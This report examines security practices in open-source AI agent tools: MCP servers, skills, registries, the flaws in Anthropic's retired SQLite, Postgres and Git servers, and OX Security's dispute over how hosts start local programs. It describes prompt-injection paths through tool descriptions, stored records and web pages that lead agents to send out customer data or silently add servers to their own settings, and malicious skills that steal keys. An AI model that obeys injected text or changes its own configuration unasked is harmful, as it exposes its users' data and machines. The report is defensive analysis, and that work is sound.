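# Security practices in community-built open-source tools for AI agents

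## Community-built agent tools and how they run

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often without a person approving each one. The model itself only produces text, so it needs other software to read a file, query a database, send mail or run a command. Volunteers, hobbyists and small teams write much of that software and release it as open source. The application that runs the agent and connects it to its tools is called the host. Hosts include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw.

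In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting hosts to tools. Before that, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate pieces of code (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). With a common standard, developers write the connecting code once for each application and once for each tool. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, or tool server.

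In December 2025, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up together. According to the announcement of the transfer (Model Context Protocol project, 2025), the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the same maintainers as before decide what goes into the protocol. Their latest revision dates from 28 July 2026. Developers can publish MCP servers without anyone's approval.

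### One installation from start to finish

A user who wants an agent to tidy the files on a laptop can look through a registry, a public catalogue of tools, and pick a server that can read and move files. In the official MCP registry, each server's name contains a GitHub account or a web domain, and the publisher must prove control of it. This gives some assurance about who published the server but none about its code. According to the Model Context Protocol project's registry documentation, the registry's operators leave security scanning to package registries such as npm, which store the code itself, and to the marketplaces that republish the catalogue. The registry also doesn't show users the tool definitions that the model will later read. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected 72,606 version records from the registry in August 2026 and found tool definitions in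 none of them, because the registry's format has no place for them.

Next the user opens the host's settings file and pastes in a few lines. In the Model Context Protocol project's tutorial for Anthropic's Claude Desktop, those lines contain the command npx, the name of a package and two folders that the server may use. Npx downloads the JavaScript package and runs it, and one of the pasted options lets it install the package without a confirmation prompt. The lines include no version number, so on the first run the laptop fetches the current version. If the server needs an online account, the user often puts the access key in the same file. Developers also keep such lines in their projects alongside the code. The dataset *MCP-Eco* (2026) contains 9,200 of these server declarations, with their launch commands.

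When the user restarts the host, it starts the server as a program on the laptop and requests a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The host passes this text to the model. If the user then asks for a folder of holiday pictures, the model matches the request against the descriptions, picks a tool and writes the inputs itself.

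Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each file operation, but other hosts don't have to. The Model Context Protocol project's draft specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves the design of that interaction to host developers. The project acknowledged in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) that developers of autonomous agents tend to treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes (walled-off environments) instead.

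Once the call goes through, the server acts with the permissions of the user's account, so it can do anything to the files that the user could. The server's own code has to restrict it to the two folders in the settings. Unless someone adds a sandbox, the operating system doesn't enforce that limit, so a mistake in the code can expose every file the user can open.

### Remote servers, skills, plugins and wrappers

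The server in this example is local, meaning that it runs on the user's machine and outsiders normally cannot connect to it over the network. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, usually a cloud platform, and the host reaches it over the web. Its mistakes are less likely to damage the user's own files, but the user sends it data and often credentials. Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that the popular cloud platforms give such a server a public address without requiring a login, and that the MCP specification also treats login as optional. Unless the developer adds a login check, anyone who finds the address can call the tools.

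Remote servers are catching up with local ones and may have passed them. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted the servers in the official MCP registry twice. Between 14 July and 22 August 2026, the share that were local only fell from 50.4% to 43.6%, while the share that were remote only rose from 42.6% to 49.7%. Afsar warns that two counts are too few to establish a trend.

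A skill does a similar job without a server. It is a folder that contains a file of plain-language instructions, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. The agent loads the instructions when a request seems to call for them and runs the scripts with its user's permissions. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and opened it to everyone in December. Hosts adopted it quickly. By July 2026, nine of the eleven coding agents in *Harness Engineering* (2026) supported skills, and eight supported MCP.

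Writing a skill takes no programming, which is much of its appeal. Li and colleagues nevertheless consider the design a step backwards for security. An MCP tool has defined inputs, but a skill consists entirely of instructions, with nothing to separate what the agent should obey from what it should only read. They compare both with the ChatGPT plugins of 2023–24, which ran only on the provider's machines and had to pass a review before publication. (OpenAI closed the plugin system in April 2024, after few developers or users had adopted it.) The harm a skill can do depends on the host. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, which has since added isolation modes.

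Today's plugins are installable packages that add skills, tool servers or commands to a host, so a user who installs one may be installing half a dozen programs. According to *@skills* (2026), a Claude Code plugin can bundle skills, MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that the host runs automatically at set moments. A Codex plugin may contain skills, connectors to online services, or both.

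"Wrapper" is a looser term for software built around a model or protocol to make it easier to use. Agent frameworks are wrappers, and so are gateways, which put many servers behind one connection. The Model Context Protocol project's repository of reference servers lists a framework that turns an existing web service into a set of agent tools without any configuration. A flaw in a wrapper can affect everything built on it.

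### Who writes the tools, and how many there are

The MCP steering group maintains few servers. When last updated, its repository held seven and listed thirteen more that the group had retired. All are reference implementations, meaning example code that shows how the standard works, and the group warns in a notice at the top that they are not ready for production use. The rest come from companies, small teams and individuals. Padilla compares the result to the early years of npm, with fast growth, many single-author packages and few ways to review them.

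The official registry also began as a community effort. In February 2025, MCP's two creators asked the teams behind the server directory PulseMCP and Block's open-source agent Goose to help build it. The Model Context Protocol project (2025) launched a preview that September. The registry remains lightly staffed, and *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities.

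Agents now write some skills themselves. *Harness Engineering* describes an agent called Hermes that writes and repairs its own skills based on tasks it has finished. It also describes a component of Google's Gemini CLI that uses past sessions to draft changes to skills for a person to review.

The largest figures are the least useful for judging scale. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries in July 2026, up from 97 million in December 2025. Those downloads include every automated rebuild of programs that use the libraries, so they show growth but not how many people use MCP. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gathered 414,733 raw records of marketplace listings from many catalogues, but the same server can appear in several of them.

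Counts from the official registry are firmer. Afsar found 16,548 servers there on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. Kraishan found 21,643 in August. These counts are probably consistent, because at Afsar's growth rate of about 195 servers a day, the registry would have passed Kraishan's total around 9 August.

Many of those entries do not work, however. Afsar drew 400 local servers at random from those published through npm and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. Of these, 48.8% responded, 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed to start. Some of the failures may have been temporary, but so high a share is hard to reconcile with a policy of removing servers that do not work. Skills have their own marketplaces, including OpenClaw's fast-growing ClawHub. Li and colleagues report that the larger collections hold hundreds of thousands of packages and that the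 major ones do not require a security review.

### Prompt injection and ordinary coding flaws

Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that the model treats as instructions although the user did not write it. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and cannot reliably tell which to follow. A tool's description can also contain such text, because the model reads the description before choosing a tool.

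How much damage follows depends on what else the agent can do. The programmer and writer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Building on this idea, the MCP maintainers conclude that a tool that searches mail can't be called safe or dangerous on its own, because the risk depends on the whole session. Users routinely combine servers from several authors, and even a careful author may not know which other tools theirs will run alongside.

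Some old programming mistakes are more dangerous in agent tools. One is path traversal, where a tool meant to open files in one folder does not properly check where a requested path leads. In a program that only its owner operates, this may do little harm, since the owner could open those files anyway. In an agent, the model supplies the path, perhaps just after reading a page that a stranger wrote, so the stranger can indirectly choose the input. The same applies to command injection, where a program passes unchecked input to the operating system's command line, and to SQL injection, its equivalent for databases. MCP's specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, and even a local server that no outsider can contact needs this check.

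People can overstate the risk from these flaws, because an attack works only if the attacker gets text in front of the model and the model follows it. If the host asks for approval, the user also has a chance to refuse. A flaw that is serious in an unattended agent may be minor in a closely watched one, which makes these flaws hard to rate.

### Advisories, CVEs and severity scores

Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it to the maintainer privately, and the details become public after a fix or an agreed delay, often 90 days. This is called coordinated disclosure. The maintainer then publishes a security advisory, which lists the affected versions, the severity and the fix. The flaw may also receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a standard identifier. A CVE does not mean that anyone has exploited the flaw, and a small project may have no CVEs only because nobody has examined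 it.

Severity scores usually follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score reflects how an attacker would reach the flaw, whether the attacker needs an account or some action by the user, and how bad the consequences could be. It does not account for how many people run the software. Organisations sometimes score the same flaw differently, so it matters who assigned the score.

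Public advisories also lag behind what researchers know. Padilla tested 414 internet-facing MCP servers in July 2026 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. When Padilla's paper came out, the advisories for 19 of them were public and the other 49 were still under embargo.

### Four levels of evidence

Claims about insecure agent tools rest on very different kinds of evidence, and headlines often blur them.

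| Level | What someone has established | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner finding | An automated tool flagged a possible flaw | Whether the flaw is real |
| Confirmed vulnerability | A person verified the flaw | Whether attackers can reach it in actual use |
| Exposed installation | Outsiders can reach a running copy | Whether that copy has a flaw, and whether anyone has abused it |
| Known attack | Someone used the software against its users or operators | How many people it harmed |

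Kraishan checked 294 scanner findings by hand and judged 165 (56%) to be real. Accuracy varied with the type of flaw. Of the 42 warnings about dependencies without a fixed version, 39 were real, compared with only 7 of 42 about command injection, one of the more alarming types. Correcting for false alarms reduced the share of servers with a high-severity problem from 11.1% to about 7.6%. One person did all the labelling, so the exact rates are uncertain, but Afsar cites a larger study, MCPZoo, in which a manual check also confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts.

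Padilla reports that the internet-scanning company Censys had identified more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP endpoints by May 2026. Some of these are public on purpose. Known attacks do not always involve a coding flaw, since a malicious skill can work exactly as its author intended. Li and colleagues describe a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations and stole access keys from developers' machines, though the number of installations is not the number of victims. They also list among real-world incidents a December 2025 case in which researchers ran ransomware through a skill. This demonstrated that the method works, but it ranks below an attack on actual users.

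### What mature projects do

The practices of established open-source projects are a fair standard for agent tools. Most developers of these tools are unpaid and have no contractual obligations to their users, so the standard is good practice, not a legal duty.

- A security contact. The project tells people where to report a flaw privately, commonly in a file called SECURITY.md, and someone reads the reports.
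- Advisories. Maintainers announce flaws publicly once a fix is ready, including flaws they found themselves.
- Fixed versions. Each repair comes out as a numbered release, so users can tell whether they have it. Maintainers also update the packages their own code depends on; Red Hat, the open-source software company, recommends automated checks for known flaws in those.
- Least privilege. A tool gets only the access its job requires. A server that answers questions about a database, for example, should not be able to delete its tables.
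- Safe defaults. The settings that apply when the user changes nothing should be the cautious ones, because many users will never change them.

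## Anthropic's retired database servers and their copies

On 29 May 2025 Anthropic retired fourteen of its twenty reference servers for MCP. The retired servers included one for SQLite, a small database that fits in a single file, and one for PostgreSQL (Postgres), a database that many businesses run. Both servers had security flaws. Anthropic moved the code to a read-only archive and stopped maintaining it, but other people already had copies, and anyone could still install the Postgres server from npm.

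### The SQLite server

Programs query these databases in a language called SQL. A SQL injection flaw arises when a program puts outside text, such as a customer's message, directly into a query. The database receives a single string that doesn't mark which words the programmer wrote, so it may run part of the message as a command. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the customer's text separately, so that the database treats the text as data.

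The security company Trend Micro found that Anthropic's SQLite server inserted unchecked text into its queries. The company's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a support desk that keeps customers' tickets in the database. Someone who exploited the flaw could plant instructions among the tickets, and an agent that trusts stored records might follow them and mail out customer data. Trend Micro constructed this scenario and reports no attack on a real user.

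Trend Micro reported the flaw privately on 11 June 2025, thirteen days after Anthropic archived the server. Anthropic replied that the repository was an archived demonstration, so the flaw was "out of scope". Anthropic did not plan a patch, so Trend Micro published repair instructions for people who had copies.

An outside contributor, eilonc-dev, had already warned about the same server on 9 April 2025 in *Fix* (2025), which proposed a stricter check on the tool that writes to the database. According to its documentation, the tool accepted only three kinds of statement, but it actually refused one kind and accepted all others. A maintainer labelled the problem a bug, then closed the proposal unmerged on 29 May, explaining that the project had archived the server to reduce maintenance.

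Parameterised queries only partly solve the problem, because the server runs queries that the model writes. Trend Micro's sample fix lets the agent supply values separately from the query and blocks requests that seem to contain several statements. If the model still writes a customer's words straight into the query, the parameters give no protection.

### What 5,000 forks can show

A fork is a copy of a repository under another GitHub account. Trend Micro wrote that people had forked or copied the SQLite server more than 5,000 times, and that many of the copies were probably in production.

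That figure almost certainly covers far more than the SQLite server. GitHub counts forks for a whole repository, and this one held twenty servers and a long list of links to other people's. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects, recorded 4,817 forks of the repository in early May 2025, which is consistent with a total just over 5,000 a few weeks later. The count kept rising after the SQLite code was removed, reaching 10,968 by June 2026, according to the project catalogue legost.in.

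People also fork for reasons other than running the code. An outsider who wants to propose a change on GitHub normally starts with a fork, even to add a product to the list of links. The contributor eilonc-dev, for example, used a fork to work on making the SQLite server safer. But a fork count leaves out everyone who installed the server as a package or pasted its code into their own project.

Retiring code does not remove it from forks, which stay as they are until their owners update them. One fork of the Model Context Protocol repository still has the list of servers from just after the archiving, and a fork from a month earlier would still contain the SQLite server with no sign that anyone had retired it. Trend Micro did not establish how many of the copies are in use, so its remark about production use is a guess.

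### The Postgres server

Anthropic's Postgres server let an agent look through a database and run queries on it, and was supposed to be read-only. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that the server could still be used to change data. It ran each request in a read-only transaction, in which Postgres blocks changes to data, but it accepted requests containing several statements, and the restriction did not reliably cover all of them. Anyone able to influence the agent's queries could therefore alter or delete data that the owner believed was protected.

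The possible damage depended on the database account. If the owner had connected the server through a read-only account, Postgres would have refused the changes. Datadog Security Labs recommends such an account in any case, but notes that it isn't a complete fix, because different users' requests could share a connection and one user could still disrupt another's queries.

Datadog's researchers write that they would never let users run their own SQL in an ordinary application. An agent that answers open-ended questions about a database needs roughly that freedom, so the programmer can't write the query in advance and leave blanks for the values. The fix uses a closely related feature, the prepared statement, to limit each request to one statement, and it closes the connection after every call.

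Anthropic had plenty of time to release this repair. The flaw was in the first version, from 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported it through the disclosure platform HackerOne eight days later. Ecosyste.ms dates the last version on npm, 0.6.2, to 4 December 2024. Datadog found the flaw independently and sent Anthropic a report with a finished patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April, Datadog gave the patch to Zed Industries, which makes a code editor and had its own fork of the server, and Zed released a repaired version the same day.

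Anthropic fixed the code in its repository on 29 May and archived the server the same day. It did not publish the fix to npm or Docker Hub, the two places from which people installed the server.

### Downloads since the retirement

Anthropic marked the npm package as deprecated on 10 July 2025, which means the maintainers no longer recommend it but people can still install it. In August, Datadog Security Labs counted about 21,000 npm downloads a week and another 1,000 of the Docker version.

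By spring 2026 the npm figure had roughly tripled. The table combines counts from Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* with later ones from Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*. Pauly's last two figures appear to be for March and April 2026.

| Month | npm downloads in the month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 81,935 | Ecosyste.ms |
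| About August 2025 | 89,487 | Ecosyste.ms |
| November 2025 | 100,059 | Pauly |
| March 2026 | 301,440 | Pauly |
| April 2026 | 312,391 | Pauly |

Pauly sells a competing product and has a reason to make the old server look alarming. But the security company Socket gave a similar figure in April 2026, listing 61,057 downloads in a week in *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres*. In Socket's *@yawlabs/postgres-mcp*, the page of a rival package last updated in August 2026, the package's maker, Yaw Labs, puts the old server at only about 20,000 downloads a week. Yaw Labs cites Datadog's research on the same page and may have repeated Datadog's year-old count. If it didn't, downloads fell sharply over the summer.

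Like the download counts for MCP's main software libraries, these figures include automated runs, and Pauly accepts that much of the total comes from tests, demonstrations and new projects. Library downloads were also growing fast over roughly the same period, so the old server's downloads may only have risen as part of that wider growth. Even so, people kept installing the server after it was deprecated.

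Part of the reason is that the package is, according to Pauly, the first Google result for "postgres mcp server", and people who arrive from an old tutorial or a chatbot's suggestion may never see the archive. Pauly also writes that the npm page has no notice of the archiving, which seems to conflict with the deprecated status that Ecosyste.ms recorded. Users could easily miss such a notice anyway, because the host often runs the install command in the background.

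In April 2026, the README of the Model Context Protocol repository listed the Postgres server as archived but still included settings that users could paste into Claude Desktop to install it, with no version number. By December 2026, the Model Context Protocol documentation advised users to pin every server to an exact version and to update the pin after a security fix. However, the official Postgres package has no patched version to update to.

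### Repaired forks and replacements

People who want a safe version have to switch to someone else's package. Zed's fork has had the fix since version 0.1.4. For SQLite, the GitHub developer neverinfamous announced a repaired derivative in *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)* in September 2025. It supports parameterised queries and includes tests for eleven types of injection. The parameters are optional so that existing queries keep working, which means their protection depends on the agent using them.

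Yaw Labs wrote one of the many newer Postgres servers from scratch. It accepts only one statement per request, but it had just 741 downloads in the week that Socket recorded. The server directory Glama counted 1,109 PostgreSQL servers in its *20 Best PostgreSQL MCP Servers, Compared (September 2026)* (2026). Anthropic has not released a successor, so users must choose among these servers without an official recommendation.

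People who choose a server by name can install a malicious package by mistake. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, describes an npm package that imitated the name of the official Postgres server. Its installation code sent details of the user's machine to an outside address.

### The Git server

Anthropic archived fourteen servers in May 2025 and later returned one of them, its Git server, to the maintained list. That server lets an agent read and change repositories managed with Git, the version-control system that most programmers use.

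On 24 June 2025 the security start-up Cyata reported that Anthropic's Git MCP server did not enforce its main restriction. A user could limit the server to one repository, but the code never checked the agent's requests against that limit. A second flaw let the agent create a repository in any folder. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, Anthropic marked the report "informative" a day later and did not accept it at first.

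Cyata sent a second report on 6 July. It had found that the server passed unchecked text to the Git program as options, which could let an attacker overwrite files. It had also found a way to run code on the user's machine if the agent could write files through another tool, as many coding agents can. An attacker could exploit all of these flaws through prompt injection. Anthropic reopened the report on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and committed a fix on 17 December, almost six months after the first report.

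Users get the repair by updating, and Cyata tells them to install version 2025.12.18 or later. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic also removed the tool for creating repositories. The three flaws received CVEs, and automated scanners can use records such as OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) to recognise old versions.

The Hacker News (2026) lists the flaw in option handling as high severity (8.1) under version 3 of the scoring system but medium (6.4) under version 4.

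### A demonstration under an official name

Anthropic's best defence is that it never offered the database servers as finished products. Trend Micro agrees that the SQLite code was clearly a reference implementation, not meant for production. In the archive's README, which Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* reproduces, the maintainers state in capital letters that they give no security guarantees, and they rule out further fixes. Anthropic's *Security Policy* excludes reference servers from its bug bounties. No project can maintain every example forever, and removing the Postgres package from npm would have broken setups that people relied on.

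But the labelling was weaker when people made many of these copies. The Ecosyste.ms snapshot shows that in early May 2025 the README called the servers reference implementations but didn't warn against using them in production. It also advertised "secure, controlled access to tools and data sources" and described the Postgres server as read-only. The package had MCP's official name and started with one command, so a developer in a hurry could reasonably have taken it for the standard way to connect an agent to Postgres.

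Flaws in example code also matter because developers learn from examples. Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, told SiliconANGLE that the Git server was "the one developers are expected to copy". It is not known whether these flaws spread through copying. Node.js Security describes a similar read-only bypass in a Postgres server from the database company Xata, and Akamai found SQL injection in a server for the Apache Doris database, but programmers have made this kind of mistake independently for decades.

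The "reference implementation" label also doesn't explain why Anthropic repaired one server and not another. The Git server is a reference implementation too, but Anthropic still maintained it, so it got a fix and three CVEs. Anthropic's decision not to patch the SQLite server after retiring it was defensible. The Postgres case is harder to defend, because Anthropic had received a report in November 2024 and had working repaired code by the time it archived the server. One last npm release would have delivered that code to every new user whose settings didn't specify a version, including those who copied the project's own example. Instead, the archive's README refers anyone with production needs to the maintained repository, whose servers aren't meant for production either and don't connect to databases.

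## The dispute over how MCP starts local programs

In April 2026 the security company OX Security objected to something Anthropic had designed on purpose, unlike the flaws in Anthropic's Git server, which were mistakes that Anthropic eventually repaired. When a host uses a local MCP server, it runs whatever program is listed in its settings, so anyone who can write those settings can run a program on the host's machine. OX called this a critical flaw in MCP itself, but Anthropic said it was expected behaviour and declined to change the design.

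### How a host starts a local server

A host and a local server exchange messages over stdio (standard input and output), the text channels that an operating system gives to every program. Under the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the host first starts the server with the command and arguments in its settings, such as "python" and a file name.

Developers of hosts can leave this step to a software development kit, a library that handles the protocol. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes from OX's full report, the official kits cover ten programming languages and all behave the same way. A kit can't determine in advance whether a program is an MCP server, so it starts the program and waits for a suitable reply. If none comes, the kit returns an error, but the program has already run by then, as OX Security points out in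 *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*.

This hardly matters on a personal laptop, because the person who edits the settings owns the machine and could run the same program without MCP. The risk appears when somebody else can influence the command. Cantina, another security company, draws the trust boundary in the same place and lists a language model and a writable settings file among the possible sources of untrusted input.

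### How outsiders came to write the settings

Many wrappers have a web page where users can add tool servers, so each member of a team that shares one copy of an agent builder can connect tools from a browser. Several of these wrappers also accept local servers, as a desktop host does. These servers run on the operator's machine, alongside the wrapper, rather than on the user's. Whoever fills in the form therefore chooses a program that runs on the operator's machine, where it can often reach the operator's access keys and databases.

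The danger depends on who can open the page. LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, required an account, so the main risk was users the operator shouldn't have trusted. Bisheng also required an account but let anyone register. LangFlow, an agent builder owned by IBM, required no login. Its developers designed it to run on a single machine, but OX Security found 915 copies on the open internet.

Coding agents have a related problem because they can edit the settings file themselves. A prompt injection on a website could lead an agent to add a server that the user never asked for. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* reports that the code editor Windsurf applied such a change without asking the user. Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all ask for at least one approval, so their vendors don't consider this a vulnerability. OX objects that users may approve the edit without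 knowing what is in it.

### What OX counted, tested and estimated

OX first raised the issue in November 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026). It wrote to Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published its analysis in mid-April. The Hacker News (2026) names Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, Mustafa Naamnih, Nir Zadok and Roni Bar as the researchers behind it. By the time it published, OX had made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects, which produced at least ten CVEs.

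The strongest evidence is that OX ran its own commands on six live platforms with real users, which is more convincing than finding a flaw only in source code. The flyingpenguin post says OX took over thousands of public servers, but OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* claims successful tests on only the six platforms.

OX's announcement cites "7,000+ publicly accessible servers." flyingpenguin gives the exact number as 7,374 and the source as Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The post calls all of them vulnerable. A Shodan search can show that outsiders can reach a machine and often what software it runs, but usually not whether they can change its launch settings. To confirm that for every server, OX would have had to run commands on thousands of strangers' machines.

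OX estimates "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances" but doesn't explain in its announcement how it reached that figure. Penligent's *MCP STDIO RCE, The Agent Execution Boundary Failed* warns against reading this as 200,000 internet-facing servers that anyone could attack today. VentureBeat's headline, *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, is easy to read that way.

OX's total of more than 150 million downloads is an even weaker measure of reach. The flyingpenguin post attributes 73 million to MCP's Python kit, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP, a popular framework for building servers. These add up to 152 million, so they probably account for the whole total. But FastMCP depends on the Python kit, so one installation can be counted twice. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* also notes that automated systems inflate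 download counts, as they do for the old Postgres server.

OX also submitted a harmless test package to eleven registries, and nine accepted it. This reflects badly on how the registries review submissions more than on how MCP starts programs. Even a perfectly safe launch function would start a malicious server if the user had chosen to install it.

Other researchers had already found the same kind of flaw in individual projects. OX Security lists five such CVEs from 2025 and 2026, including one in LibreChat, a self-hosted chat application, and one in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own debugging tool. These earlier reports are independent evidence of the pattern, which matters because OX sells security products and had an interest in a dramatic announcement.

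### Which projects have a fix

OX's announcement includes a table of ten CVEs. In August 2026 the table still marked only three as patched, and OX's separate advisory lists a fixed version for only one of those three.

| Project | Status in OX's table | Versions in OX's advisory |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Patched | Stable fix in 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | Patched | All versions affected, with an update promised |
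| DocsGPT | Patched | 0.15.0 affected; hosted service repaired |
| Upsonic | Warning | All versions affected; a warning from 0.72.0 |
| Windsurf, GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz | Reported | No fixed version |

"Reported" doesn't reliably indicate a project's current state, because some of these six may have released fixes that OX never added to its table. The table also has at least one error: it gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number, while the advisory gives Jaaz a different one. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, which reported that more than ten high and critical vulnerabilities had been patched. The number of patched vulnerabilities may have been confused with the number of CVEs, which is roughly ten.

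Several affected projects are missing from the table. LangFlow has no CVE, and OX Security lists every version as affected. OX reported the flaw to LangFlow on 11 January 2026 and got its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March, after repeated attempts to reach the maintainers. Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, fixed its hosted service, but OX still lists all versions of the open-source code as affected. Anyone who runs their own copy of Letta has to check separately whether it has the fix.

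Other maintainers rejected the reports. Some replied that their product is meant to let users run code, and others said they already run that code in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but notes that an intruder could still use the machine's computing power for free, for instance to mine cryptocurrency.

### The case for a safer default

OX wanted Anthropic to change the development kits so that every project built on them would benefit. Its most modest proposal was that the kits refuse to run an arbitrary command unless the developer had switched on an option whose name warns that this is unsafe. Alternatively, developers could set up a list of commands in advance and let users choose only from it. According to flyingpenguin, OX also proposed blocking high-risk programs by default and requiring signed security manifests from publishers in the registries.

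The best argument for changing the kits is that developers of dozens of products, including MCP's own debugging tool, passed untrusted text to the same kind of function. It is not very plausible that all of them were just careless. OX complains that the kits gave developers no warning at that point. A developer who thinks of the form as a way to "add a server" may not realise that it also lets a visitor run any program. One change to the kits would also take much less work than separate repairs in every project, particularly where volunteers do the repairs in their spare time.

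OX's most telling example is Flowise, another agent builder. Its developers had noticed the danger and allowed only certain programs, but OX got past the restriction because some of those programs can start others. The flyingpenguin post treats this as proof that developers can't do the job Anthropic has left to them. It is evidence that the job is difficult, but it also counts against blocking risky programs in the kits, since Anthropic's list could have the same gap. A preset list would have to specify the allowed arguments as well as the programs.

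### The case for leaving it to developers

The function exists to start a program that the developer names. The kit receives that name as text, with nothing to show whether the developer typed it or a stranger entered it in a web form. Only the application has that information, so it is the natural place for a check. VentureBeat presents a version of this as Anthropic's strongest technical argument: filtering the commands would either break stdio or move the dangerous part one layer down.

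ARMO, another security company, compares starting a local server to installing an npm package, which can also run a stranger's code with the user's permissions. Patch Day Alert reports this comparison and ARMO's advice to treat MCP servers as carefully as other packages. The comparison works well for someone choosing a server for a laptop, but less well for a shared web application, where one person picks the program and another bears the damage.

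Another argument concerns flexibility. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, explains that MCP's maintainers want a universal standard, so they avoid strictly limiting what developers can do with it. A company may have good reasons to start its servers with an unusual program that no central list would include. SecurityWeek adds that GitHub was an exception in OX's tests, which suggests that a careful organisation can control installation without any change to MCP.

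It isn't clear how many of these reasons are Anthropic's. VentureBeat reports that "expected" is the only word Anthropic has explicitly put on the record, and that the company did not respond to a request for comment. The "secure default" claim comes from a reply that OX published, and OX is also the source for Anthropic's view that developers should check the inputs.

Other companies gave OX similar answers. In the replies that flyingpenguin quotes, LangChain, which makes a widely used agent framework, said the checks were the responsibility of "the application author", and FastMCP's maintainers did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Cursor's makers pointed out that the user has to accept the edit. Google acknowledged a known issue in Gemini CLI but planned no fix in the near term. The post attributes this agreement to shallow thinking about threats. It could equally mean that people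 who build these tools find the design sensible, although they would all have had more work to do if OX was right.

OX's flag holds up well against the technical objections. It filters nothing, so it can't move the danger to another layer, and the kit would not need to identify where a command came from. The flag would interrupt existing hosts until their developers switched it on, and it would achieve little on desktop hosts, because practically all of them would need it on. But a developer adding a web form would have to see the warning at least once. OX overstates the benefit when it writes that a root fix would have "instantly protected millions of downstream users". Projects would first have to update their kits, and many developers would switch the flag on without much thought.

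The weakest part of Anthropic's reported position is the claim that running any command without a warning is a "secure default." *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) says Anthropic originally designed MCP for one application, such as Claude Desktop, connecting to a server on the same machine. The default is reasonable in that setting but bad for a web application with many users, and developers now use the same kits for both.

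Anthropic made one change after OX's first report, revising its security policy to recommend that developers use MCP adapters, stdio ones in particular, "with caution". This warning is better than none, but a developer who follows a tutorial and calls the kit may never read it. The decision was also not Anthropic's alone by then, because MCP already belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation.

### The July 2026 specification and the new kits

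Under the specification of 28 July 2026, the host still starts the server as a subprocess, and the section on stdio does not limit which program the host may start. The maintainers reworked much of the rest of the protocol for shared and remote servers. They removed sessions, so that any copy of a server can answer any request, and tightened the rules for logging in to remote servers. Their release announcement mentions no new restriction on local programs.

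Updated versions of the Python, TypeScript, Go and C# kits came out on the same day, and the announcement lists neither OX's flag nor a set of approved commands among the changes. Version 2 of the Python kit was a good opportunity to add one of them, because developers already had to revise their code for several breaking changes described in Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide*. Version 1 still receives security patches, so the maintainers could also add a warning there for projects that haven't moved.

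The project's written guidance has changed more than its code. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), proposed in July 2025 and now final, requires hosts with one-click installation to show the exact command and wait for the user's approval. It came months before OX's campaign and addresses a different danger, in which an attacker tricks a laptop's owner into installing something. In a web application open to strangers, the attacker would be the user who sees the dialogue and could approve the command.

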